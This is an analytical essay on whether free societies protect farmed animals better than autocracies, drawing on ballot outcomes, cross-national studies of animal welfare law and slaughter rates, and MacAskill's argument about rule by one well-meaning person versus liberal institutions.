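If free societies can give animals only what voters are willing to give, it matters how much voters care. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research in developed countries, describes two decades of growing concern for animal welfare. But what people buy doesn't reflect this concern very well. According to Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019), 75% of American adults believe they usually buy humane products, although only about 1% of US farmed animals live outside factory farms.

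Some of these people may be right. About a quarter of American cattle are not factory-farmed, so people who eat mostly beef are more likely to avoid factory farms than people who eat chicken. But most of the 75% must be mistaken. Their ignorance is more encouraging than indifference would be, because free speech can correct it. However, they may find it convenient and prefer not to learn the truth.

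Ballots are a better test than polls, since a vote can actually raise the price of food.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Proposition 12: ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Require all farms to meet organic welfare standards within 25 years, and apply them to imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses within the city | 36% |

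When Californians passed Proposition 12, most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens, so many people evidently voted against products that they or their neighbours bought. Someone could buy these eggs and vote for the ban without being a hypocrite. A shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs bears the full cost and frees very few hens, but a voter who supports a ban helps to free millions and knows that everyone else will have to pay too.

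The cost also fell partly on people who could not vote in California. The state imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns lived elsewhere. Pork producers challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Some members of Congress have since tried to override the law. This fits selectorate theory, because pig farmers matter much more to a senator from Iowa than to a governor of California.

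In Switzerland, the farmers were voters' neighbours and the proposal would have affected nearly all animal products. The country also already had fairly strict rules. In 1978 its voters approved an animal protection law by a large majority, which led to a ban on battery cages for hens from 1992. Some who voted no in 2022 may have believed that Swiss animals were already well treated.

Denver is the most striking case. In a 2017 Sentience Institute poll, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but only 36% of voters in Denver supported one, even though the city is much more left-wing than the country as a whole. The ban would have closed a single employee-owned lamb plant, and a voter who cared about lambs could reasonably think that another plant would kill them instead. But the result also suggests that many people agree to a ban in a poll without considering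 what it would mean.

Together, the votes suggest that people in free countries will accept modest costs to reduce suffering but will not yet give up cheap meat. This is roughly what the example of the hen predicts. A cage ban passes once it costs voters less than they are willing to pay for it, so cheaper alternatives could help animals even if nobody's values changed. But if factory farming ended only because meat made without animals became cheaper, that would show little about whether free societies can correct a moral mistake that benefits them.

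### Whether the harm outweighs the good

The most radical objection is that, if animals matter a lot morally, liberal societies may have done more harm than good so far. 80,000 Hours calls factory farming the clearest candidate for the biggest moral mistake humanity is making. If that is right, factory farming is also a strong candidate for the kind of unrecognised catastrophe that Williams thinks every society is probably committing.

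A rough calculation shows how much animal welfare would have to count for the bad in factory farming to outweigh the good in human lives worldwide. Our World in Data reports that about 23 billion land animals and 111 billion fish live on factory farms at any time, which is about 3 land animals, or 16 animals including fish, for each human. Suppose that the average human life is good, and that the average life on a factory farm is as bad for the animal as the average human life is good for the person. If an animal's welfare counts for a fraction w of a human's, the bad outweighs the good when 16w is greater than 1, which means w is above about 6%. If fish feel nothing, w has to be above about 36%.

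Reasonable people could put w on either side of these thresholds. 80,000 Hours tried to convert the number of farmed animals killed each year, including invertebrates, into an equivalent number of humans going through the same slaughter. Its estimates ranged from 60 million to 800 billion, a factor of about 13,000, and it describes the conversion as extremely uncertain.

Ashbach, a political scientist at Oklahoma Baptist University, rejects the assumption that life on a factory farm is generally bad. He also thinks human interests matter more than animal ones.

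1. Humans have a higher moral status than the animals we farm, because they belong to a rational kind.
2. It is therefore acceptable to add up pleasure and pain for animals in ways that would be wrong for humans.
3. Farmed animals would not exist if people did not eat them, so we should compare their lives with never having lived, not with an idyllic life outdoors.
4. Factory farming is acceptable if any net harm to the animals, perhaps after a discount for their lower status, is smaller than the benefit to humans.
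5. It probably meets this standard in the United States today.

Ashbach defends premise 1 by appealing to widespread, long-held moral intuitions. Nearly every society has accepted eating meat, he says, and very few have accepted cannibalism. He denies that this difference is simple prejudice in favour of our own species, because most people would also give full moral status to rational aliens. But the history of slavery is a reason for caution, since acceptance of slavery was also widespread and ancient, and also benefited the people whose intuitions counted.

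The philosopher Doran Smolkin objects to premise 3 because the same reasoning would let parents raise children for fifteen happy years and then kill them for their organs. Ashbach replies that premise 2 applies only to animals. This blocks the conclusion about children, but it will not convince anyone who doubts that humans and animals belong under such different rules.

The benefits in premise 4 include more than taste. Ashbach also mentions avoiding the effort of changing one's diet, the awkwardness of refusing other people's food, higher meat prices for poor families, and the loss of farmers' jobs. He leaves out harms to people, such as the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but says a full assessment would have to include them.

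The size of the discount can determine whether farming an animal is acceptable. Suppose a chicken's life contains 10 units more suffering than pleasure, and people gain 2 units from eating it. If the chicken's welfare counts for a tenth of a human's, the harm is 1 unit and farming it is acceptable, but if it counts for half of a human's, the harm is 5 units and farming it is wrong. Ashbach leaves the discount to individual judgement. He would hardly discount an animal's mild pain but would discount its severe suffering, which matters most to critics of factory farming.

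Premise 5 is the weakest, and Ashbach is tentative about it. He suggests that animals resist death because they find life worth living, but admits that this may be mere instinct. He has also watched videos of farmers trimming beaks and castrating bulls, and thinks the animals seem less distressed than he expected from written descriptions. But a short video cannot show whether a bird is in pain for weeks afterwards, or how a sow feels after months in a crate.

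Even so, Ashbach wants reform. He thinks conditions for meat chickens are so bad that at least some improvements must be worth the cost. He recommends cage-free eggs, advises people to avoid veal, and would rather they ate pork or beef than chicken. He favours regulation wherever it would help animals more than it hurt people. So even on his view, free societies have allowed much suffering that they could have prevented cheaply. This failure is much smaller than the one his opponents describe, but most farmed land animals are chickens.

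Someone who thinks the total harm outweighs the good still has to show how much of the harm liberal institutions caused. China, which is not a liberal democracy, slaughters nearly twice as many land animals as the United States, although the United States slaughters more than twice as many per person. According to Faunalytics, the two countries that slaughter the most per person are Belarus, a dictatorship, and Guyana, which holds competitive elections. An unfree world that had grown equally rich might have farmed just as many animals, with fewer people able to object.

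## Whether democracies treat animals better than autocracies do

If autocracies treat farmed animals as badly as democracies do, factory farming is a reason to be disappointed in democracies but not a reason to prefer autocracies. Researchers have compared countries' animal protection laws, public attitudes towards animals and the number of animals slaughtered. Democracies tend to have better laws, but it is much less clear that they do less harm to animals.

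### Democracy and the strictness of animal protection laws

In *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* (2016), Holst and Martens, of Maastricht University, looked for the causes of strict animal protection laws. They expected democracy to help because people in democracies can organise more easily, governments respond more to citizens, and the rule of law is stronger. They knew of no notable study of democracy's effect on animal protection, so they borrowed the idea from research that had found that more democratic countries do less damage to the environment. The comparison is imperfect because voters are themselves harmed by pollution, unlike by the caging of hens.

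Holst and Martens measured policy using the 2014 Animal Protection Index, in which the campaign group World Animal Protection graded 50 countries from A (best) to G (worst). The countries were chosen from the largest producers of meat, eggs and dairy. The group's experts considered laws, how they are enforced, and customs that hinder animal protection. Holst and Martens had to leave out Myanmar and Niger, which had no registered animal protection organisations, because their method uses the logarithm of the number of organisations, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

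For the other 48 countries they estimated an ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes that fall into ranked grades. For each grade k, the model is:

log odds of grade k or better = a<sub>k</sub> + b₁(GDP) + b₂(democracy) + b₃(civic activism) + b₄(log₂ of animal organisations)

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding one unit to a factor multiplies the odds by e<sup>b</sup>, which is called the odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that higher values of the factor are associated with stricter policy.

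| Factor | One unit | b | Odds ratio | Significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $1,000, adjusted for local prices | −0.052 | 0.95 | No |
| Democracy | One point on the Polity scale, from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) | 0.367 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Civic activism | One point on a 100-point index of protest, news use and voluntary groups | 0.151 | 1.16 | No |
| Animal protection organisations | A doubling of the number per 10,000 km² | 0.645 | 1.91 | Yes |

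If a country has a 50% chance of getting at least a D, one more point of democracy would raise that chance to 59% (odds of 1.44 to 1), and doubling the number of animal organisations would raise it to 66%. For a full autocracy with an average density of such organisations, the model predicts an 89% chance of an F or a G.

That last prediction goes beyond the data, because no country in the sample scored below −7. Only five were clearly autocratic, with scores of −6 or less, while 33 scored at least 6. The study therefore mostly compares strong democracies with weaker ones. The relationship can also be loose. Turkey, for example, had a score of 9 at the time but got only an E.

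The sample is also so small that the analysis could miss real effects of wealth and civic activism. The two are so closely correlated (0.93) that the model can hardly separate their effects. Holst and Martens left out each in turn and found that the other still had no significant effect, but they warn against dismissing either.

Many of the democracies also belong to the European Union, which sets binding rules on farm animals for all its members, so their laws are not independent evidence about democracy.

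Even a reliable correlation would not show that democracy causes stricter laws. Something else, such as a long tradition of charity, might encourage both. The same doubt applies to the figure for animal organisations, because people who already care about animals are more likely to found them. The figure also counts each organisation's offices separately, so a group that runs shelters for stray dogs may count several times and a group that lobbies parliament only once.

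On the other hand, Holst and Martens may have underestimated how much democracy helps. Their figure of 1.44 compares countries with the same density of animal organisations. If people in democracies can form such organisations more freely, some of democracy's benefit appears in the table as a benefit of organisations.

### Animals in constitutions and laws

Zapp, Frank and Marques (2022), in *Animals in world society*, studied a much larger group of 195 countries. They recorded when each country first mentioned animals in its constitution and when it first passed a law treating animals as beings in their own right, for example by recognising that they can feel. By 2020, 53 countries had mentioned animals in their constitutions and 42 had passed such a law.

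Several of these countries are not democracies. Cuba put animals in its constitution in the 1970s, and under Azerbaijan's civil code of 2000, animals are not tangible property. The US constitution doesn't mention animals.

Zapp and colleagues estimated how various factors change a country's chance of taking such a step in a given year, if it has not already done so. Countries that had ratified more human rights treaties, or had more ties to international animal protection groups, tended to act sooner. Adding the Polity score for democracy hardly changed the results, but the score overlapped so much with the treaty measure that the researchers could not properly separate the two.

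The treaty result is hard to interpret. Taken literally, the full model for laws implies that one more unit of ratification makes a country over 200 times as likely to act in a given year. An effect that large isn't believable, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Governments can also ratify a treaty and ignore it. If some governments like to sign up to international ideals, they may pass noble laws about animals for the same reason.

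Laws can also have little effect even where courts are independent. According to an Animal Law Foundation report cited in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (Hung, 2026), officials inspected fewer than 2.5% of farms in England in 2024. They found violations of welfare law on 19% of those farms, and fewer than 1% of violations led to a prosecution. If inspectors chose farms at random, a farm that broke the law had less than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being prosecuted that year.

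Hung's index covers 24 countries from 2010 to 2022 and combines the number of animals a country uses, its capacity to enforce welfare law, and its research on farm automation. In 2022 China, Vietnam and Thailand had the worst scores, and Sweden, Kenya and Germany had the best. These scores are weak evidence that democracies treat animals better, because they include civil liberties and the rule of law, so free countries do better by definition. Hung also found no significant correlation between these scores and World Animal Protection's grades for 2020, so rankings of how well countries treat animals can differ considerably depending on the index.

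### What people think about animals

If democracy helps animals by making governments respond to citizens, countries where people care more about animals should have stricter animal protection laws. *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy* (Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a survey of 20,802 people in 23 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that companies and governments should make sure farm animals are treated well.

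Support was higher in countries with stricter farm animal laws. Each one-grade drop in a country's laws, on a scale from A to G, went with about 0.14 points less support, or 0.19 after adjustment for age, sex, education and national income. The difference between an A and a G is therefore only about one point. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether laws follow opinion or people come to approve of the laws they live under.

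Some findings by Bryant and colleagues bear on the difference between democracies and autocracies, although their study did not compare the two. They expected people to be more favourable to animal advocacy in countries with more animal organisations, but found no such relationship. They list China, India, Brazil and Indonesia as countries where people express fairly high support for advocacy but there are few organisations. China could have few because the state restricts independent groups, but the other three countries hold competitive elections, so lack of freedom can't be the whole explanation.

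Bryant and colleagues compared people's guesses about the share of their country's farm animals living on factory farms with estimates of the share of hens in cages, a rough stand-in for factory farming. The average guess was between 50 and 70% in every country with data. The estimated share of hens in cages was 50% or less in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, but at least 75% in the other 18 countries, most of which are democracies. So some democracies had moved many hens out of cages, but most had not, and by this measure their citizens underestimated how common factory farming was.

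Park and Valentino (2019), in *Animals Are People Too*, used American surveys from 1993–94 and 2008 to test whether people who support rights for disadvantaged humans also support rights for animals. After controlling for politics, religion, income and education, people who wanted the government to help with medical bills were 55% more likely than those who didn't to agree that animals should have the same moral rights as humans. Support for animal rights was also correlated with tolerance of homosexuality and support for aid to the poor.

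The same pattern appeared in state laws. The Humane Society of the United States had scored each state from 0 to 100 on its protection of animals. States that let undocumented immigrants pay in-state university tuition scored about 9 points higher than otherwise similar states. States with broader hate crime laws also scored higher, though more generous health coverage for the poor made no clear difference. But a state's score was nearly 3 points lower for each additional percentage point of its economy that came from animal agriculture.

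All these states are in one democracy, so having or lacking elections can't explain the differences between them. The differences suggest that animals benefit more from a habit of extending rights to outsiders than from elections. That fits the distinction Barnes and Buhl draw between inclusion and the other features of liberal democracy. But general compassion might explain support for the rights of both outsiders and animals. The survey questions concerned moral rights in general and experiments on animals such as dogs and chimpanzees, and many people who worry about laboratory dogs still eat chicken.

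### Whether harm falls as countries grow rich

As a country grows richer, its people can afford more meat, but they can also afford better treatment for farm animals. If they eat 50% more animals, the average animal's suffering has to fall by a third just to keep total suffering the same.

Some economists hope that the second effect eventually outweighs the first. The idea comes from Simon Kuznets, who proposed in 1955 that inequality rises in the early stages of economic growth and later falls. In an "animal welfare Kuznets curve", harm to animals would likewise rise and then fall as income grows.

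Holst and Martens review the evidence, which is mixed. Frank (2008) found the best support for the curve among pets, though only with American data. Frank found no similar decline in harm to farm animals. Lombardini and colleagues (2011) studied Finland between 1975 and 2008, when income per person roughly doubled, and found no peak in the number of animals slaughtered. Both studies relied largely on the number of animals used, so they could miss improvements in how those animals lived.

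Morris (2013) thought that equality might matter more than income. According to Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality*, he found that people ate less meat and farm rules were stricter in rich countries that were more equal. He did not find the same link between equality and farm rules across American states. He acknowledged that neither may cause the other, since a society that cares about fairness might both reduce inequality and protect animals.

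Animal experiments overall increased in high-income European countries, but those on cats and dogs showed some sign of levelling off in the richest. As people get richer, they may become kinder mainly to the animals they already like. Park and Valentino found that richer Americans were more likely to oppose painful experiments but, if anything, less likely to think that animals have the same moral rights as people.

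### How many animals each country slaughters

Laws and attitudes matter less to the total if a country farms far more animals. *Global Slaughter Index 2014* (2017), a table by the website Terrastendo based on UN data, lists the number of land animals slaughtered per person in almost every country. These are some of its figures:

| | Rich or middle-income | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Netherlands 36.1; United States 28.5; Germany 10.1; Japan 7.7 | Ghana 2.7; India 1.6 |
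| Autocracies | Belarus 35.8; Iran 21.9; Saudi Arabia 20.5; China 8.3 | North Korea 6.2; Ethiopia 1.0 |

The five highest figures belong to three democracies (Israel, the Netherlands and Guyana) and two autocracies (Brunei and Belarus). The differences within each type of regime are much larger than any obvious difference between the two types. In *Trends in Meat Production* (Muckerman, Smith and Greig, 2018), the figure is 16.4 for the European Union and 29.0 for the United States, although both are rich and democratic.

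Wealth seems to matter more. Haines, in *land animal slaughter by country*, reports a correlation of 0.45 between a country's income per person and the number of chickens it slaughters per person, so income accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. For ducks, geese and goats, there was no correlation or a negative one.

These figures are a poor guide to what people eat. As Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains, the UN data count animals in the country that slaughters them. Belgium's figure is 27.4 and neighbouring Luxembourg's is 0.7, a gap too large for diet to explain. The Netherlands' figure probably overstates how much meat its people eat because the country exports so much, while the figure for a rich country that imports its chicken understates it. The figures also leave out fish, which matters most for countries like China and Vietnam, where people farm and catch many.

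A low figure for a poor country is not much of an achievement either, because few people there can afford much meat. If Ethiopia grew rich under the same government, nothing in its politics would stop people from eating more meat.

The total harm a country does to animals depends on how they live as well as how many it kills. In 2014 Americans slaughtered 28.5 land animals per person and the Chinese 8.3. American farming would have done less harm per citizen only if its average animal suffered less than 29% as much as the average Chinese one. For Germany the threshold was about 82%. Germany's better record on cages might be enough to bring its animals' suffering below that level, but it is hard to believe that American animals suffered less than a third as much as Chinese ones.

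### Separating regime from wealth and culture

A fair test would compare countries that have different regimes but are otherwise alike. The two Koreas come close, since they shared a culture and a government until 1945. South Korea slaughtered 16.9 animals per person in 2014, nearly three times as many as the North. But South Korea is also far richer, so a comparison that ignores wealth would credit North Korea's regime for the effects of its poverty. Comparing only equally wealthy countries would avoid this problem, but it would miss any harm that free institutions do to animals by making people richer.

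Freedom doesn't always go with more slaughter. Belarus, the only dictatorship among four neighbouring former Soviet republics, slaughtered 35.8 animals per person, compared with 18.3 in Lithuania, 9.0 in Latvia and 8.9 in Estonia. All four had been under the same communist government until 1991. Trade may explain some of the difference.

The effect of culture is just as hard to isolate. Poverty may explain more of India's very low figure than Hindu respect for animals does, because Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim, had almost the same figure (1.9 against 1.6). Bryant and colleagues did find that Indian Hindus felt closer to cows than other Indians did. People can also avoid an animal's meat without caring about the animal. In Malaysia and Indonesia, Muslims felt much less connected to pigs than other people did, because Islam regards pigs as impure.

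National averages also hide differences within countries. *Beyond the Unitary State* (Chaney, Jones and Narayan, 2023) makes this point about Britain, where Scotland and Wales have some power over their own animal welfare policy. In the United States, Arizona has banned crates for pregnant pigs while Kansas allows them. A national democracy score can't explain this difference, but the states' farming interests might.

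None of the studies of regime type measured whether animals' lives changed after countries became democratic or stopped being so, which would help answer the question. The studies also provide very little evidence about totalitarian regimes, which are too rare for statistical analysis. They can't settle how animals would fare in a future led by China's Communist Party either, since that future society might be far richer than China is now.

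The evidence on animal welfare offers little support for preferring autocracy to liberal democracy. More democratic countries generally have stricter animal welfare laws, and a few of them have moved many hens out of cages. The strongest evidence for autocracy would be a rich country without free elections that farmed few animals and treated them well, but none of these studies identifies one. However, the studies describe ordinary autocracies, whose rulers mostly have no special interest in animals, so they cannot rule out that a ruler with such an interest would do better.

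## Whether one well-meaning ruler could do better than a free society

A ruler who cared about animals could ban factory farming without persuading anyone who eats meat. Without having to face an election, the same ruler could give digital minds rights or spend heavily on people who will live in a thousand years. If voters have no reason to correct the worst mistakes of free societies, giving a good person absolute power looks like a possible remedy.

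In an online discussion of his *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill sketched an argument that leads towards rule by one well-meaning person, though he does not recommend it. He described the argument as something of an afterthought and said he strongly shares the usual presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised institutions. Still, he felt torn, and thought the argument could matter a great deal if it was right. It is harder to answer than most defences of autocracy because in it he accepts that free societies have done better so far.

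### Why past success might not carry over

Someone pointed out to MacAskill that competition between people, companies and countries has often worked better than coordination. He largely agreed about the past, but doubted that today's decentralised world looks so good once we count animals and the risk of human extinction. He also gave three reasons why liberal institutions might lose their advantages once AI can do everything humans can.

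One argument for a free society today is that extra wealth does less and less for people as they get richer, so it makes sense to spread resources widely, and there is a lot to gain from trade. This may not be true of someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives, for whom the billionth galaxy is as useful as the first. Another argument is that liberal democracy is very good for science and economic growth, but this advantage would disappear if every society eventually learned everything useful. Finally, liberal institutions help people with different aims avoid conflict, but in future someone could design beings who already agree, and MacAskill suspects there are other ways to keep the peace.

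Goldstein and Salib answer similar arguments. Two civilisations that both want as much of the universe as possible can still gain by specialising. One might be better at building engines and the other at turning matter into computers. Every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, so both can end up with more if they cooperate. Discoveries may also never run out. In computer science, working out what machines can compute led to a long series of inventions.

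They also consider a superintelligent planner who only wants to maximise welfare. Under ideal conditions, markets are Pareto efficient, and governments can redistribute wealth if they dislike the result, so the planner could not improve on this, except perhaps through lower running costs. But a market can be efficient and still leave hens in cages, so this argument is much stronger for humans than for animals.

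Designing beings who agree would certainly prevent conflict, but it would also leave nobody with a reason to point out the designer's mistakes.

### Easygoing liberalism

Gambling on a ruler makes sense only if a free society would probably turn out much worse than the best possible future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could. They criticise "easygoing liberalism", their name for the view that a future is about as good as it could be if people are rich and free to live as they like.

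MacAskill and Moorhouse think a future that would delight most people could still lose most of its possible value through a single mistake that its inhabitants might never notice. In their example, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

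A future civilization might be too small, since a flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as one solar system. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, lives full of friendship and achievement waste resources that could have produced more bliss, but if friendship and achievement matter too, a universe of blissful machines would be a terrible loss. People might own digital minds that enjoy their work, which might still be wrong. But if digital minds get the vote and soon outnumber humans, anything distinctively valuable about human life could disappear. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

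To compare futures, MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 100%. A future is worth 50% if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. They conclude that many futures that seem wonderful are worth less than 50%, so we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to any of them. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They also say that someone can accept the ranking and still refuse the gamble, because it may be very wrong to risk other people's lives this way.

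Goldstein and Salib say they are not easygoing liberals, because they strongly favour futures with far more people who are also far richer. But institutions that allow such a future don't guarantee that anyone will choose it.

The criticism is about values, and it applies to rulers as much as to voters. A ruler would also have to decide how many people there should be, what makes their lives good and what rights digital minds should have. The long list of possible mistakes is a reason to think that a free society will fall well short of the best future, but not yet a reason to think that a ruler would come closer.

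### When value rises in proportion to resources

MacAskill's argument about rulers starts from linear views of value, on which twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing around 10<sup>22</sup> stars. On a linear view, a perfect society around one star would achieve about one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the possible value. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be roughly 10<sup>17</sup> times better than a guarantee of that society.

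Many people would reject linear views for that reason, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the implication seems fanatical. But they find the alternatives problematic too. One alternative puts an upper limit on how good the universe as a whole can be. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range even this view is almost linear.

The usual objection to autocracy is that the wrong person might end up in charge. MacAskill thinks this relies on risk aversion that makes sense for a single country but not for the whole universe. On a linear view, a real chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed acceptable one. He applies the argument only to autocracy outside our solar system. People here could keep their freedom, which on a linear view would sacrifice almost no value.

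If value is linear in resources, giving everything to a randomly chosen ruler has the same expected value as dividing resources equally. Suppose 30% of people would use resources perfectly and the rest would waste them. A random ruler has a 30% chance of producing 100 units of value, so the expected value is 30. Equal division produces 30 for certain, and would be the better choice if resources had diminishing returns. So on a linear view, one ruler does better only if he is better than the average person, or if one person in control can do something that many people cannot.

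Dividing the resources can work better if groups trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want the comfortable utopia described above, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Trade works much less well between two groups with different linear views, because each wants to use every galaxy in its own way.

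Dividing resources can also avoid a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each expect to gain more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all contest. If two equal rivals fight over 100 units and destroy 20 of them, each can expect 40, compared with 50 each if they share equally.

However, sharing power creates opportunities for extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless a rival who does care hands over resources. If people carry out even a few threats like this on a large scale, they could destroy much of the value of the future. A single ruler of everything would have no rivals to threaten him, which seems to be a real advantage, although a strong legal system might also prevent such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't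 sure that everyone would agree to such a system or that it would last.

### When value depends on many things at once

MacAskill thinks the case for a single decision-maker gets stronger if the value of the future is the product of many dimensions. A huge and happy civilisation could then be worth very little because it got one important thing wrong. A person's life can work a little like this, since someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money may still have a fairly bad life if they are severely depressed.

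Suppose the future has ten dimensions, each of which has a 50% chance of going perfectly and a 50% chance of going so badly that it is worth zero. If the dimensions are independent, the chance that all ten go well is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. MacAskill thinks one person making all the decisions would produce this kind of correlation.

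The advantage disappears if we add the dimensions instead of multiplying them. If each contributes a tenth of the total value, the expected value is 50% whether they are correlated or not. Correlation then only makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

The benefit of correlation also shrinks when success comes in degrees. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, each dimension can have any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. With ten independent dimensions, the expected value is still about 0.1%, but with perfect correlation it is 1/11, or about 9%. A consistent ruler must also be excellent on every dimension, because getting each one 70% right produces a future worth only 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3% of the maximum.

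Nor would one person's successes be perfectly correlated. Someone may understand happiness very well and be completely wrong about digital minds. Suppose there is an even chance of getting a wise ruler or a foolish one, and that the wise one is more likely to be right about each dimension:

| Wise ruler's chance on each dimension | Foolish ruler's chance on each dimension | Overall chance that all ten go well |
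|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The ruler's average chance on each dimension is 50% in every row, so the differences come entirely from correlation. With no correlation, a free society would need an 84% chance of getting each dimension right to match the 17% in the third row, and a 93% chance to match the 50% in the last row. Self-correction matters here because a society that keeps finding its mistakes should do better on each dimension than one with a single attempt. A free society's successes would probably be correlated too, since good education and open debate help with many questions at once.

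A ruler may be unable to provide some of the dimensions of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention autonomy and diversity as possible examples. If an autocracy scores 10% on autonomy and 100% on nine other dimensions, the product is only 10%. Someone who thinks value is multiplicative and that autonomy is one of the factors therefore has a strong reason to oppose autocracy.

Even if correlation is very valuable, it doesn't require one ruler for the whole universe. Suppose a thousand regions each have their own decision-maker, and each region has a 50% chance of getting everything right. On a linear view, the expected total is 50% of the maximum, the same as under a universal ruler with the same chance. People could also compare the regions, copy the successful ones and perhaps leave the others. Together, MacAskill's two assumptions may therefore support unified decisions within each region,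 but they give no reason to put every region under the same person. A universal ruler would have an advantage only in things regions can't decide separately, such as preventing wars and threats between them.

### How likely success would have to be

Goldstein and Salib give an example that can be used to test the gamble on a well-meaning ruler. In it, a well-meaning group could seize power for a 20% chance of a future worth 50, or accept a certain future worth 45. They aimed the example at viatopia, MacAskill's proposal for a society that can steer itself towards an excellent future, but it also applies to his argument about rulers.

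If a free society is worth L, a successful ruler S and a failure F, then the ruler's chance of success must be at least (L − F) / (S − F) for the gamble to be worth taking. The result depends heavily on all three values:

| Free society | Successful ruler | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 0 | 90% |
| 45 | 50 | −50 | 95% |
| 15 | 50 | 0 | 30% |
| 15 | 50 | −50 | 65% |
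| 10 | 90 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 90 | −90 | 56% |

The first row is Goldstein and Salib's example, and the third uses another figure they consider for the liberal future. The last two rows are closer to MacAskill's estimates, since he expects the future to achieve only 5 to 10% of its potential if humanity survives. His figure is an average over all kinds of future, so the free ones could be better. But if a free society would achieve only 10%, and a ruler's failure would be no worse than extinction, a ruler with even a modest chance of creating a near-best future would be the better bet. Goldstein and Salib's example looks decisive partly because their liberal future is almost as good as what the ruler could achieve.

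The result also depends on how much damage a failed coup does. If it left the liberal society completely intact, the attempt in their example would be worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 45 = 46, slightly more than the 45 from not trying. The attempt is worthwhile only if a failed coup leaves a future worth more than 43.75. It is hard to believe the damage would be that small, since governments often respond to attempted coups with emergency powers and purges. A successful coup by someone with terrible values would be much worse.

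MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little from the reflection of people with power, so it is doubtful that a ruler has even an 11% chance of creating a near-best future. If one person in a thousand would find the right values and act on them, a randomly chosen ruler has a 0.1% chance of being such a person. If 5,000 randomly chosen people share power, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is, and that person may be able to bargain for part of what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat concentrated power as an obstacle to a very good future. They also warn that majority rule can be an obstacle, because a majority may ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority rightly values.

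### Who actually seizes power

A randomly chosen ruler might still be better than the kind of person who tries to take over the world. Althaus and his co-authors worry most about fanatics, by which they mean people who are certain they know the truth, hate everyone on the other side and will use any amount of violence. They also worry about malevolent people, who have strong tendencies towards narcissism, manipulation, psychopathy or sadism.

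They argue that fanatics are more likely to attempt a coup because they are sure of their cause and despise compromise. Fanatics may also be better at it, since they are loyal to one another, willing to die and untroubled by killing. Lenin and Mao both took power by force. Hitler tried and failed, and later used violence and terror to destroy German democracy from within. A very kind and open-minded person would be unlikely to attempt a coup and would probably be bad at it.

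Suppose 1,000 people are in a position to seize power, of whom 950 are well-meaning and 50 are fanatical or malevolent. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second try, and the second group is twice as likely to succeed, only about a third of successful rulers will be well-meaning. Suppose also that each well-meaning ruler has an even chance of creating a future worth 90 and otherwise creates one worth zero. If the other rulers' futures are also worth zero, the expected value of rule by one person is about 14, which is higher than the 10 assumed for a free society. But if the other rulers' futures are worth even −7, the free society is better, and if they are worth −90, the expected value of rule by one person is about −47.

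Althaus and co-authors are unsure how strong this selection is. AI might let people take power with a lot of manipulation and very little bloodshed, which would attract people who aren't fanatics. They think fanatics and malevolent people might then be only somewhat more likely to try. In the example, if both groups were equally likely to try and to succeed, the expected value would be 38, even with fanatical rule at −90. That result depends on the generous assumption that a well-meaning ruler has an even chance of getting everything right. If the chance were 5%, a world where every ruler was well-meaning would be worth only 4.5.

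Another problem with relying on good intentions is that many fanatics are sincere, and some people have committed atrocities because they thought morality required it. Someone who is catastrophically wrong may feel just as well-meaning as someone who is right about everything. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post introducing his essays, MacAskill warns that some twentieth-century utopian movements were extraordinarily harmful. He is especially wary of plans based on a narrow idea of the perfect society, because we probably know very little about what the best futures would be like.

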